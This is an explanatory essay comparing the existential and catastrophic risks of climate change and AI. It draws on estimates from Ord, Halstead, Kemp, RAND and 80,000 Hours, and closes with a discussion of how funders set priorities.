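| Warming by 2100 | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.5 °C | 95% | 10 million | 9.5 million |
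| 3.5 to 6 °C | 4.5% | 100 million | 4.5 million |
| More than 6 °C | 0.5% | 4 billion | 20 million |

The last row has a probability of only 1 in 200 but accounts for 59% of the 34 million expected deaths. An analyst who planned only for the most likely warming would miss most of the expected harm. But if the chance of passing 6 °C is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, and the middle row's probability rises to make up the difference, the last row accounts for only 12% of the total. An analyst cannot determine from temperature records which of these two small probabilities is right.

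Weitzman's work on climate economics took this reasoning to its limit. If the probability halves but the damage triples with each extra degree, then each degree adds 1.5 times as much expected damage as the one before, and the total grows without limit. In practice the total is finite, because there is only so much fuel to burn and only so many people who could die. But it may keep growing well beyond the temperatures that most researchers study.

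### Damage to health, food and economies

Heat and floods already kill people. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the recent effects of climate change. According to the summary of Halstead's report, the highest estimate of extra deaths from heat is close to five million a year. The summary also describes this as a 1% rise in global deaths, which would be about 600,000. Even five million deaths a year from now until 2100 would total about 370 million, less than half of the 830 million needed to reach the 10% threshold.

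Rising seas are a smaller threat to life because people can anticipate them. A rise of half a meter would displace 72 million people if governments did nothing, but dikes and other measures could reduce that to fewer than half a million, according to 80,000 Hours. Parts of Tokyo sank during the twentieth century, which had the same effect as a four-meter rise in sea level, and the city adapted.

Food shortages are the most likely way for climate change to kill far more people. Halstead doubts that even 9.5 °C of warming would destroy global agriculture, and expects the world to produce more food at 4 °C than it does today because improvements in farming should outpace the damage. 80,000 Hours thinks more than 10 °C would probably end farming in India and places with a similar climate. One expert the group consulted guessed that drought and failed harvests would kill hundreds of millions of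 people at 13 °C.

These estimates mostly concern average production, but just a couple of very bad years can cause a famine. Halstead accepts that several major crops will fail together more often, but argues that production will be falling from a higher level when they do. That is reassuring as long as export bans don't keep the food from the people who need it.

Ancient climates provide rough evidence of what could happen at temperatures nobody has experienced. Kemp writes that global warming probably played a central part in each of the five great mass extinctions, and a 2021 study found that 5.2 °C of warming would probably cause another. Halstead draws the opposite conclusion from more recent warm periods. About 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by 5 °C over 3,000 to 20,000 years, and life generally flourished.

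The difference in speed weakens Halstead's comparison. Even if the ancient warming took only 3,000 years, it averaged 0.17 °C per century. Warming from 1.3 °C in 2024 to 2.7 °C in 2100 would average about 1.8 °C per century, roughly eleven times as fast. But humans might survive a mass extinction of other species, because they can store food, build shelters and move crops to new regions.

Estimates of economic damage are even less reliable. Economists usually extrapolate from the past relationship between weather and economic output, but no year in their data had 3 °C of global warming, let alone 6 °C. They also struggle to model war or the collapse of a government, which could cost more than the heat itself.

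### How societies respond

Similar climate shocks can do very different amounts of harm. Kemp cites Caracol, a Maya city-state that went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of trouble, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The biggest difference seems to be that by then the city was suffering from war and inequality. Droughts and small changes in climate also appear to have contributed to the fall of dozens of other states, including the Khmer and Western Roman empires.

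Ancient collapses linked to drought show that climate can help bring down a state, but we can't use them to estimate how likely that is. Historians who study a collapse look for a drought, but few people study the droughts that had little effect. Ancient states were also poorer than modern ones and had much weaker trade links, so they got less outside help, but their problems also spread less to other states.

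Research on modern conflict is somewhat more useful. Climate change can trigger or worsen fighting where governments are weak and ethnic divisions are deep, but nobody knows how this relationship would change at higher temperatures. Most of the fighting would probably be within countries. Warming could also lead to war between great powers, perhaps through water shortages in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, but 80,000 Hours calls this part of the argument "pretty speculative".

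Attempts to control the temperature could create risks of their own. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would be relatively cheap and might make the typical outcome less severe, but it would make the worst case more severe. If a war or pandemic stopped the program, the warming it had masked would return when people were least able to deal with it.

### The case that researchers neglect catastrophe

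In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had barely studied how warming could lead to mass death or extinction. Kemp's later chapter gives some measurements of the gap. In a survey of IPCC authors by the journal *Nature*, over 60% of those surveyed expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100. Yet less than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in the IPCC's reports refer to 3 °C or more, and the share has been falling. Kemp and colleagues proposed four lines of research:

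- extreme states of the Earth's climate in the long term
- the ways that warming could cause mass death and illness
- the fragility of societies
- combined assessments that include climate change alongside other catastrophic threats

A few researchers have tried to trace how one crisis leads to another, and Kemp considers work by Catherine Richards and colleagues perhaps the best study so far. Richards's team used 41 studies to map the connections between climate change, food insecurity and societal collapse, which they defined as population loss through conflict, death and emigration. There is evidence for the individual links, but the map doesn't show how often a failed harvest would lead to collapse, because the strength of each link depends on local conditions.

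*Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard et al., 2021) examines how climate damage might reinforce itself. Ecological damage weakens societies, and weakened societies do more ecological damage, for instance when a government short of money stops protecting its forests. Beard and colleagues call the worst version of this a "global systems death spiral". A model that calculates climate damage while holding society constant would leave out this feedback. But a disaster can also lead people to cut emissions or strengthen their institutions, and it is unclear which effect would usually be stronger.

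The most dramatic estimates come from actuaries, who calculate risk for insurers and pension funds. Insurers must stay solvent even in rare, terrible years, so actuaries pay close attention to the worst plausible losses. The UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries applied this approach to the planet in *Planetary Solvency* (2025), written with scientists at the University of Exeter. They warned that the world could lose half its economic output between 2070 and 2090. They also associated 2 °C of warming by 2050 with more than two billion deaths, and 3 °C by 2050 with more than four billion.

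The second case assumes much faster warming than current projections. Climate Action Tracker expects the world to pass 1.5 °C around 2030, and UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1 °C, which gives roughly 1.9 °C in 2050. The first case is quite plausible, since Tandon and Keating write that UNEP's 2025 report gave a 21% to 33% chance of exceeding 2 °C by 2050. Combining this with the actuaries' death toll would imply a chance of about one in four that two billion people die within a generation. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the link between temperature and deaths, for which the evidence is poor. The actuaries' report is therefore a weak basis for estimating the probability of bad outcomes, though it makes a good argument for planning around them.

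#### Burgess and colleagues' reply

The environmental economist Matthew Burgess and colleagues answered *Climate Endgame* in the same journal with *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated* (2022). They objected that researchers already give extreme futures a lot of attention, because many studies of climate impacts use RCP8.5 and other implausibly high emissions scenarios. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

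Both sides are partly right about neglect because they describe different parts of the literature. A study of maize yields under RCP8.5 covers an extreme climate but not whether a government would survive the bad harvests. There may be too many studies that assume very high emissions and too few on what moderate emissions could do to a fragile society. High warming is also possible without high emissions if climate sensitivity is high, so high temperatures are still worth studying even if the high-emissions scenarios are implausible.

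### The case that extinction is very unlikely

Researchers who have tried to put a number on the existential risk from climate change have mostly arrived at very small ones:

| Estimate by | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe through indirect effects | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction caused directly by climate change | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
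| 80,000 Hours | Contribution to other existential risks | About 1 in 10,000 |

The argument that climate change is unlikely to cause human extinction directly is strong. Even with 13 °C of warming, much of the planet's land would be cool enough to live on, and people could still grow food in many places. If all the ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 meters and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry. Extinction would require something to kill everyone in the remaining habitable areas, including people who had decades to prepare.

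80,000 Hours also considers whether the science might be badly wrong. The IPCC bases its estimate of climate sensitivity on several independent kinds of evidence, which are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. This is a fair reason to trust the estimates of warming, but it gives much less support to estimates of what people would do in a much hotter world, which lack such independent evidence.

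The estimates of indirect risk are less certain. 80,000 Hours arrives at an indirect risk of 1 in 10,000 by guessing that climate change's contribution to other risks is at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its direct risk of 1 in a million. But a hazard's direct risk is a poor guide to its indirect risk. A diplomatic insult can't kill everyone directly, for example, but it could help start a war. An earlier version of the profile put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000, so these numbers are best treated as rough judgments that may change again.

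Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, also checked the estimate in a more informative way, by estimating the risk from a nuclear war caused by climate change. He thinks the chance of such a war is probably much less than 10%, giving climate change only partial blame for wars that also have other causes. If the chance is 1%, he calculates that the resulting existential risk is less than 1 in 100,000. This assumes that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such wars would permanently end humanity's prospects, a figure critics can dispute directly.

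Kemp thinks Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill answered an easier question than the one they set out to answer. Ord asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. Both concluded that it would not, but a civilization could collapse on a habitable planet with plenty of farmland. Kemp also calls Ord's precise figure largely baseless, and says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown, or any other suspected cause, could lead to extinction.

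To show how climate change could contribute to human extinction, Kemp describes a world that has warmed by 4 °C by 2075. After a giant hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the stratosphere, which worsens international tensions. A nuclear war breaks out, and the nuclear winter that follows ends the spraying program. A few billion survivors then face 4.5 °C of warming within decades, along with depleted fisheries and an altered smallpox virus that escaped from an abandoned laboratory. They can't rebuild their industry because the easily mined fossil fuels are gone, and they eventually die out.

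Any story with this many steps is improbable. If it had seven steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have a less than 1% chance of happening, and some of these steps look much less likely than 50%. Kemp offers the story only as an illustration, and many other routes could lead to the same end, so the total probability could be far larger than that of any one story.

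### Where the two sides part

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that heat alone will kill everyone, and both sides agree that climate change could make other disasters worse. They disagree about how to count those effects. The low estimates follow a method like this:

R = Σ ΔP(k) × P(X | k)

R is the indirect existential risk from climate change, and k is another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. ΔP(k) is the amount by which climate change raises the probability of k. P(X | k) is the probability that k becomes an existential catastrophe if it happens. The sum includes every catastrophe that climate change could make more likely.

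If climate change adds one percentage point to the probability of nuclear war, and one such war in 1,000 is existential, then the risk through nuclear war alone is R = 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which matches Halstead's estimate. If climate change adds five points and one war in 50 is existential, then R = 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, which matches Ord's. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd, and no evidence clearly favors one over the other.

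Kemp's objection also applies to the formula itself, which treats climate change as something that happens before the other catastrophe. In the 2075 story, climate change also does harm afterward by ruining the conditions for recovery. P(X | k) is therefore higher in a hotter world, and an analyst who takes it from studies of nuclear war in today's climate will underestimate R. The error could be large or small. Halstead and Hilton would reply that a long chain of possible interactions doesn't justify a high probability, especially when researchers have found little evidence that climate change causes wars between major powers.

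The estimated risk depends heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. 80,000 Hours considers a climate catastrophe that kills a billion people very unlikely, though it says it has thought less about this question than about extinction. But a full-scale nuclear war could kill more than five billion people, according to research that Kemp cites. If climate change has a 1% chance of causing a war on that scale, as in Hilton's example, it has at least a 1% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity. The existential risk from the same war could still be less than 1 in 100,000. The difference depends mostly on whether the survivors would recover.

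## Comparing AI risk with climate risk

The estimates in the last two sections are not directly comparable because they cover different outcomes and periods. The 2026 panel estimated deaths from AI by 2100, Carlsmith estimated the probability of a permanent loss of control by 2070, and most of the climate figures concern extinction or lasting collapse, often without a date. To compare the risks, Toby Ord gave each one a probability on a single scale. A RAND team working for the US government decided that a single scale would hide too much and compared the risks mainly in words.

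### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. A table in the book breaks this down by cause. The interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) covers most of the figures, and the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses the rest.

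| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
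| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

On these numbers, AI is 100 times as dangerous as climate change, but Ord reached the two figures in different ways. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He made no such calculation for climate change because he knows of no mechanism by which warming would plausibly end civilization for good. Most of his 1 in 1,000 estimate is an allowance for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. He thinks some allowance is reasonable because nuclear weapons had existed for nearly four decades before scientists discovered nuclear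 winter.

Ord considers each estimate accurate to within a factor of about three. Even if he had overestimated AI risk and underestimated climate risk by that much, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. The forum post describes this margin of error as surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject and suggests that some of the estimates could be 10 to 50 times too high or too low. If the same two errors were each a factor of ten, both risks would be 1%.

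The post also discusses what Ord meant by "unaligned AI". He focuses on a system that seizes control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual transfer of power to AI. If the 1 in 10 estimate covers only a seizure of control, the total risk from AI is higher than the figure in the table.

Baum (2022), in *Book Review*, praises *The Precipice* but faults Ord for focusing on the most extreme outcomes, trusting too much in civilization's resilience, and taking a quantitative approach to the risks. The criticism about resilience affects the climate estimate much more than the AI estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that climate change has a 2% chance of causing a worldwide collapse. A 5% chance that survivors fail to recover would then make the existential risk 0.1%, Ord's figure, while a 25% chance would make it 0.5%. The AI estimate would barely change, because a system that had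 taken control of the world could stop people from recovering however resilient they were.

#### How Ord's view has changed

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated the main numbers and said that no risk had changed enough to alter them. He thought climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower middle of the standard scenarios, well below the worst one. The IPCC had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, making extreme warming less likely. He later seems to have become less confident. On the talk's EA Forum page, a reply that appears to be his mentions the long run of exceptionally hot weather and suggests that "mixed" might describe climate risk better.

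Ord also called the picture for AI mixed. Competition between the largest technology companies had made matters worse, but governments had started to take the risk seriously. He was somewhat encouraged by language models, which learn a lot about human values from human writing and do not inherently pursue goals of their own. He was less reassured by late 2025, when he said in the podcast episode *Toby Ord* (2025) that newer training methods had made the systems behave more like agents again, which he considered unsafe. He also said the case for AI risk had become less speculative since 2020, and AI now posed the most risk, especially this decade.

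In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 2020 estimate, a 50% chance of superhuman AI within a century, was for something slightly different, but it is hard to reconcile with a median of 2038. If the first factor in his calculation rose to 90% and the second stayed at 20%, his estimate for AI would be 18%. This is only a rough guide to his present views, because he may have changed his mind about the second factor too.

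### RAND's comparison in words

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND researchers carried out this assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets.

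The team decided not to center the assessment on probabilities, partly because the evidence is too thin. AI is entirely new, and scientists poorly understand the processes that would cause extreme climate change. Expert estimates would not solve the problem, because the team would have little confidence in a number from any source. They also doubted that a single number was a good way to compare such different processes, and wrote that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Asteroids have left craters and follow orbits that astronomers can calculate, people have felt the effects of climate change for a long time, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe.

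Instead, Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could cause harm, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They looked at four kinds of consequence:

- deaths
- damage to ecosystems
- breakdown of economies and governments
- loss of human capabilities, such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings

The last category means that a permanent loss of control to AI can count as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Their main findings on AI and climate change were as follows:

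| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Main consequences | Worsens nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; could destabilize society and infrastructure; could disempower people | Death, disruption and less stable ecosystems, followed by slower economic growth and reduced human capabilities |
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions about safety and use | Warming of 2 °C is likely and would be catastrophic locally or regionally; warming above 4 °C has a chance of less than 1% and could be catastrophic |
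| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Observed ecological change and robust near-term temperature forecasts, but much uncertainty about tipping points and later decades |
| Next decade | Risk seems to be rising, by an unknown amount | Risk seems to be rising |

A chart in Willis and colleagues' assessment shows each hazard's geographic reach and the quality of the evidence about it. AI and climate change each have two entries. For AI, one covers its effects on existing risks and the other covers unaligned artificial general intelligence. For climate change, one covers the natural disasters it makes worse and the other covers the crossing of global climate thresholds.

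*Global Existential Risks*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, emphasizes that RAND does not identify climate change as an existential risk and describes its risks as local and regional. This is a fair summary of what RAND expects from 2 °C of warming, but it leaves out the small chance of more than 4 °C. RAND also focused on the direct effects of each hazard. Most of the existential risk from climate change would come from indirect effects such as war, so RAND's assessment is weak evidence that the total risk is negligible.

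Leaving out probabilities can mislead readers. The RAND team estimates that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years but gives no comparable number for an AI catastrophe, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the risk is small. Willis and colleagues warn against the similar mistake of treating low confidence in an estimate as low probability. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to describe the risks only in words, since a "serious" risk could mean one in a million or something far higher. An official dividing a budget between AI and climate change has to make some assumption about their relative size, and others can challenge that assumption more easily if it is stated as a number. The most useful format is probably a number with a RAND-style description of the evidence beside it.

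Benjamin Boudreaux, one of RAND's authors, sees more resemblance between the two risks than Ord's table suggests. At a 2024 RAND event, he said AI, like climate change, might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that gradually weakens institutions and people's control over their lives. If he is right, researchers could track the damage from AI as it builds up, much as they track warming.

### How international bodies place the two risks

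*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026) lists five risks, with climate change first and AI in military decision-making fourth. The list isn't based on a common measure of size, so the order doesn't show which risk is largest. The climate chapter is also broader, covering the whole problem from emissions to tipping points, while the AI chapter covers one use of the technology. The foundation's main argument is that human-made risks are connected and "cannot be addressed in isolated silos".

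UN bodies have grouped AI and climate risk together without determining which is larger. Sundaram and Mani's UN-commissioned review, for example, classes both as endogenous. The UN's regular climate assessments, from the IPCC and the UN Environment Programme, estimate warming and its effects but do not compare them with the risk from AI.

### Making the comparison fair

A comparison is only fair if both estimates refer to the same outcome and the same period, treat indirect effects in the same way, and come with a statement of how good the evidence is. The choice of outcome makes an especially large difference here:

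| Outcome | AI | Climate change | AI risk divided by climate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | 2–10% | About 1% | 2–10 |
| Existential catastrophe within a century | About 10% | 0.001–0.1% | 100–10,000 |

The AI figures come from the 2026 panel and from Ord. The 1% for climate change is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes a 1% chance that climate change causes a full-scale nuclear war, and it leaves out famines that happen without a war. The figures below it come from Halstead and Ord, and Halstead's has no stated end date.

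AI is the larger risk in both rows, but by very different amounts. Most people who make these estimates expect the survivors of a war or famine to rebuild, but nobody could rebuild freely under an AI system that had taken permanent control. Someone who cares mainly about preventing mass death therefore has much less reason to set climate change aside than someone who cares only about existential catastrophe.

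When two estimates cover different periods, an analyst can convert both to annual risks:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

P is the risk over the whole period, n is the number of years and p is the risk per year. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century becomes 0.105% per year, and his 0.1% for climate change becomes about 0.001%. Estimates with the same total risk can have different annual risks. A 10% risk by 2070 is about 0.24% per year from now, while a 10% risk by 2100 is 0.14%.

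The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is unrealistic for both hazards. Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, it converts Ord's estimates to 3.1% for AI and 0.03% for climate change. But if people build transformative AI around 2038, most of the AI risk could fall within those 30 years, making the true figure closer to 10%. Climate risk would probably be concentrated later, when the planet is hotter, so a short period makes AI look worse relative to climate change.

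Ord partly corrects for this by dating a catastrophe to when people can no longer prevent it, rather than to when people die. If emissions in 2090 made a collapse in 2200 unavoidable, he would count the collapse in this century.

Estimates can also differ in what they assume about policy. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 includes the efforts he expects people to make, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk would be about 1 in 3 if people mostly kept ignoring these dangers. Many climate projections assume that governments keep their current policies. Comparing such a projection with an AI estimate that assumes better regulation would make climate change look relatively worse than it is.

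The quality of the evidence also depends on the outcome being estimated. Climate scientists can measure the early steps toward a catastrophe, but nobody has observed a modern global civilization collapse or an AI system take over the world. Good temperature measurements therefore do not make the climate estimate in the second row of the table much more reliable than the AI estimate.

### When one risk makes another worse

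Ord's table lists the risks separately, but he also estimates the size of risk factors, conditions that make other catastrophes likelier or worse. He does this by asking how much the total existential risk would fall if the condition disappeared:

F = R − R₀

R is the total risk in the world as it is, R₀ is the total without the condition, and F is the size of the risk factor. Ord guesses that removing the threat of war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of the total risk. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points, which is 17 times his figure for climate change in the table.

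He gives a rough range of 0.1 to 1 percentage points for climate change as a risk factor, mainly because it uses up money, attention and diplomatic goodwill that could go toward other dangers. At the top of that range, AI is only about ten times as important as climate change, instead of 100.

Climate change could add more existential risk through a small effect on AI risk than it does directly. Suppose that without climate stress, there is a 50% chance of superhuman AI and a 20% chance of losing control of it, which makes AI risk 10%. Then suppose droughts and migration disputes worsen relations between the United States and China, and they fail to agree on safety rules for AI. If this raises the chance of losing control from 20% to 22%, AI risk rises to 0.5 × 22% = 11%. The extra percentage point is ten times the direct climate risk of 0.1%. Even an increase from 20% to 20.2% would match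 the direct risk.

Nobody can measure such small differences, so these numbers show only that the indirect effect could be larger than the direct one. Climate damage might also reduce AI risk by slowing the economy and delaying advanced AI, giving researchers more time to make it safe.

Timing also limits how much climate stress can add to AI risk. If the world passes 1.5 °C around 2030 and warms by another 0.1 °C every five years, warming will be only about 1.7 °C in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. Climate stress would have had little time to do further damage to international cooperation. It would matter more to AI risk if advanced AI arrived in the 2060s or later.

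#### Why the estimates do not add up

People who forecast AI risk are forecasting it for the real world, which includes climate change. If climate stress raises AI risk from 10% to 11%, a good forecaster will say 11%. An analyst who then adds a percentage point for climate change's indirect effect counts that point twice.

The table continues the example, with a direct climate risk of 0.1%:

| World | Total risk | Reduction from today |
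|---|---|---|
| As it is | 11.1% | None |
| Without climate change | 10% | 1.1 points |
| Without AI | 0.1% | 11 points |
| Without either | 0% | 11.1 points |

The separate reductions add up to 12.1 points, although there are only 11.1 points of risk to remove. One point is counted twice because removing either hazard would eliminate it. An analyst can still use the figures to judge one change at a time, but adding them together overstates the total risk.

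Even direct risks overlap, because more than one disaster could happen in the same century. The rows of Ord's table add up to 19%, but if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.8%. Ord's rounded total is 16.7%. The overlap is small here, but it would grow if the risks were larger or more closely linked.

#### AI as a risk factor

An analyst who counts the indirect effects of climate change should also count those of AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace several ways that AI could contribute to other catastrophes without ever reaching human-level intelligence:

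- **Nuclear war:** a race to develop AI could increase tension between nuclear powers, and AI-assisted hacking could make it easier to spy on an enemy's forces, which might encourage a first strike.
- **Pandemics:** recommendation algorithms can spread false claims about vaccines, and AI tools could help someone design a pathogen.
- **Climate change:** the same algorithms can spread misinformation that makes it harder for the public to agree on a response.
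- **Dystopia:** AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to have little effect on natural hazards such as asteroids, apart from generally weakening society's ability to respond. They offer these links as hypotheses and do not estimate their strength. They deliberately leave out most of the ways that AI could reduce these risks, so we can't tell from their analysis whether the overall effect is harmful.

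AI's effect on pandemics could matter most, because Ord rates engineered pandemics as the largest specific danger after AI. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he warned that language models could enable more people to make a catastrophic pathogen. If AI were responsible for a tenth of his 3.3% estimate for engineered pandemics, its contribution would be 0.33 percentage points, more than three times his estimate of the direct risk from climate change. In his table, this risk would appear under pandemics rather than AI.

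### AI's effect on emissions

AI also contributes to climate change directly, because data centers use a lot of electricity. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate, made when models were far smaller, that training one language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Almost 200 million such training runs would equal a year of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also put the technology industry's share of global emissions in 2020 at 3% to 3.6%.

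Projections of total electricity use are more informative now. The International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to double their consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 article *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

If data centers use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, and each kilowatt-hour releases 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide, they would emit roughly 450 million tonnes that year, or about 0.8% of the 58.4 billion tonnes that the world emitted in 2025. Five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1 °C of warming, so data centers running at the 2030 level until 2100 would add roughly 0.01 °C. Ten times as much electricity use would add about 0.1 °C. These emissions matter for climate policy, and a new gas plant can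 matter a lot to people who live near it, but the added warming does little to change the risk of a global catastrophe.

AI could also reduce emissions, for example by helping engineers design better solar cells or run power grids more efficiently. Cutting emissions elsewhere by about 0.8% would offset the emissions from all the data centers in this calculation. But those reductions are not guaranteed, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that companies also use AI to find and extract oil and gas.

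AI could affect carbon emissions much more through the rest of the economy than through its own electricity use. If an AI-driven boom raised world emissions by 10%, it would add about 13 times as much carbon dioxide as AI's data centers do. If AI instead made clean energy so cheap that countries abandoned fossil fuels a decade early, it would prevent far more emissions than the data centers produce.

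## Ranking the risks by priority

Someone with money to spend on reducing risk needs to know how much the next dollar would achieve, which depends on more than the size of the risk. A large risk can be a poor target if nobody knows how to reduce it or if other people already fund every good idea. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives an example of each. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think it would be very hard to stop. Vaccinating children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so another donor may add little.

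### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, created the usual method for estimating what the next dollar would achieve, and 80,000 Hours developed it further. The method splits the estimate into three ratios:

- **Scale** = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** (or solvability) = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
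- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When an analyst multiplies the ratios, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel. The result is good done per extra dollar, which the EA Forum post *formalizing the cause prioritization framework* identifies as marginal cost-effectiveness.

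Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills a million people a year and the world spends $500 million a year fighting it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 lives a year. An extra $1 million would increase spending by 0.2%. If each 1% increase in spending solves 0.2% of the problem, the extra $1 million would save 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 400 lives a year.

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem:

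S = k × log₂(R) + constant, so dS/dR = k / (R × ln 2)

S is the share of the problem solved, R is the resources spent on it, and k is the share that each doubling solves. The second expression gives the effect of one more dollar, which is inversely proportional to R. If one problem already receives 100 times as much money as another, its scale multiplied by its tractability must be 100 times as large for the next dollar to do as much good.

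The three factors vary so widely that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and then adds the scores. For example, a problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, 4 for neglectedness if 10,000 people work on it, and 4 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, for a total of 24. One more person working on it would reduce the risk by 10 × 1% / 10,000 = 0.00001 percentage points.

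### The 80,000 Hours ranking

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts three problems nearly tied at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change follow. The list covers more than existential risks because the group wants to know where one more person could do the most good of any kind.

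AI has been at or near the top since 2016, while climate change has moved down. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (October 2024) moved climate change from the top category to sit alongside global health. One reason was that annual climate finance had nearly doubled in a few years, from $640 billion to $1.265 trillion. The group also thought that extreme warming had become less likely and that climate change was much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction. It accepted that climate change might be more tractable than some of its top problems, because falling emissions are a clear sign of progress, but didn't think this made up for the extra funding and lower risk.

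80,000 Hours turned further toward AI in 2025. In April, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) committed the group's proactive work to the transition to AGI, arguing that companies might plausibly build AGI within a decade and that people had done fairly little to reduce the risks. In June, *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and described the focus on AI as "a significant bet". 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its placement of climate change relies mostly on older research.

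The ranking also depends on 80,000 Hours' values. The group says that if it gave up its views about AGI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain payoffs, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rise in the ranking. But it thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top for someone who cares only about people alive today and expects AGI by 2030.

A rough calculation supports this. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million of today's people in expectation. A study by R. Daniel Bressler, which 80,000 Hours cites, projects 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1 °C of warming and 9 million with 2.4 °C. One percentage point of extinction risk is therefore about as bad as 4.1 °C of warming, even without counting future generations. However, Bressler's figures include only deaths from heat, not from famine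 or war.

### Where the main funders put their money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety grants in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

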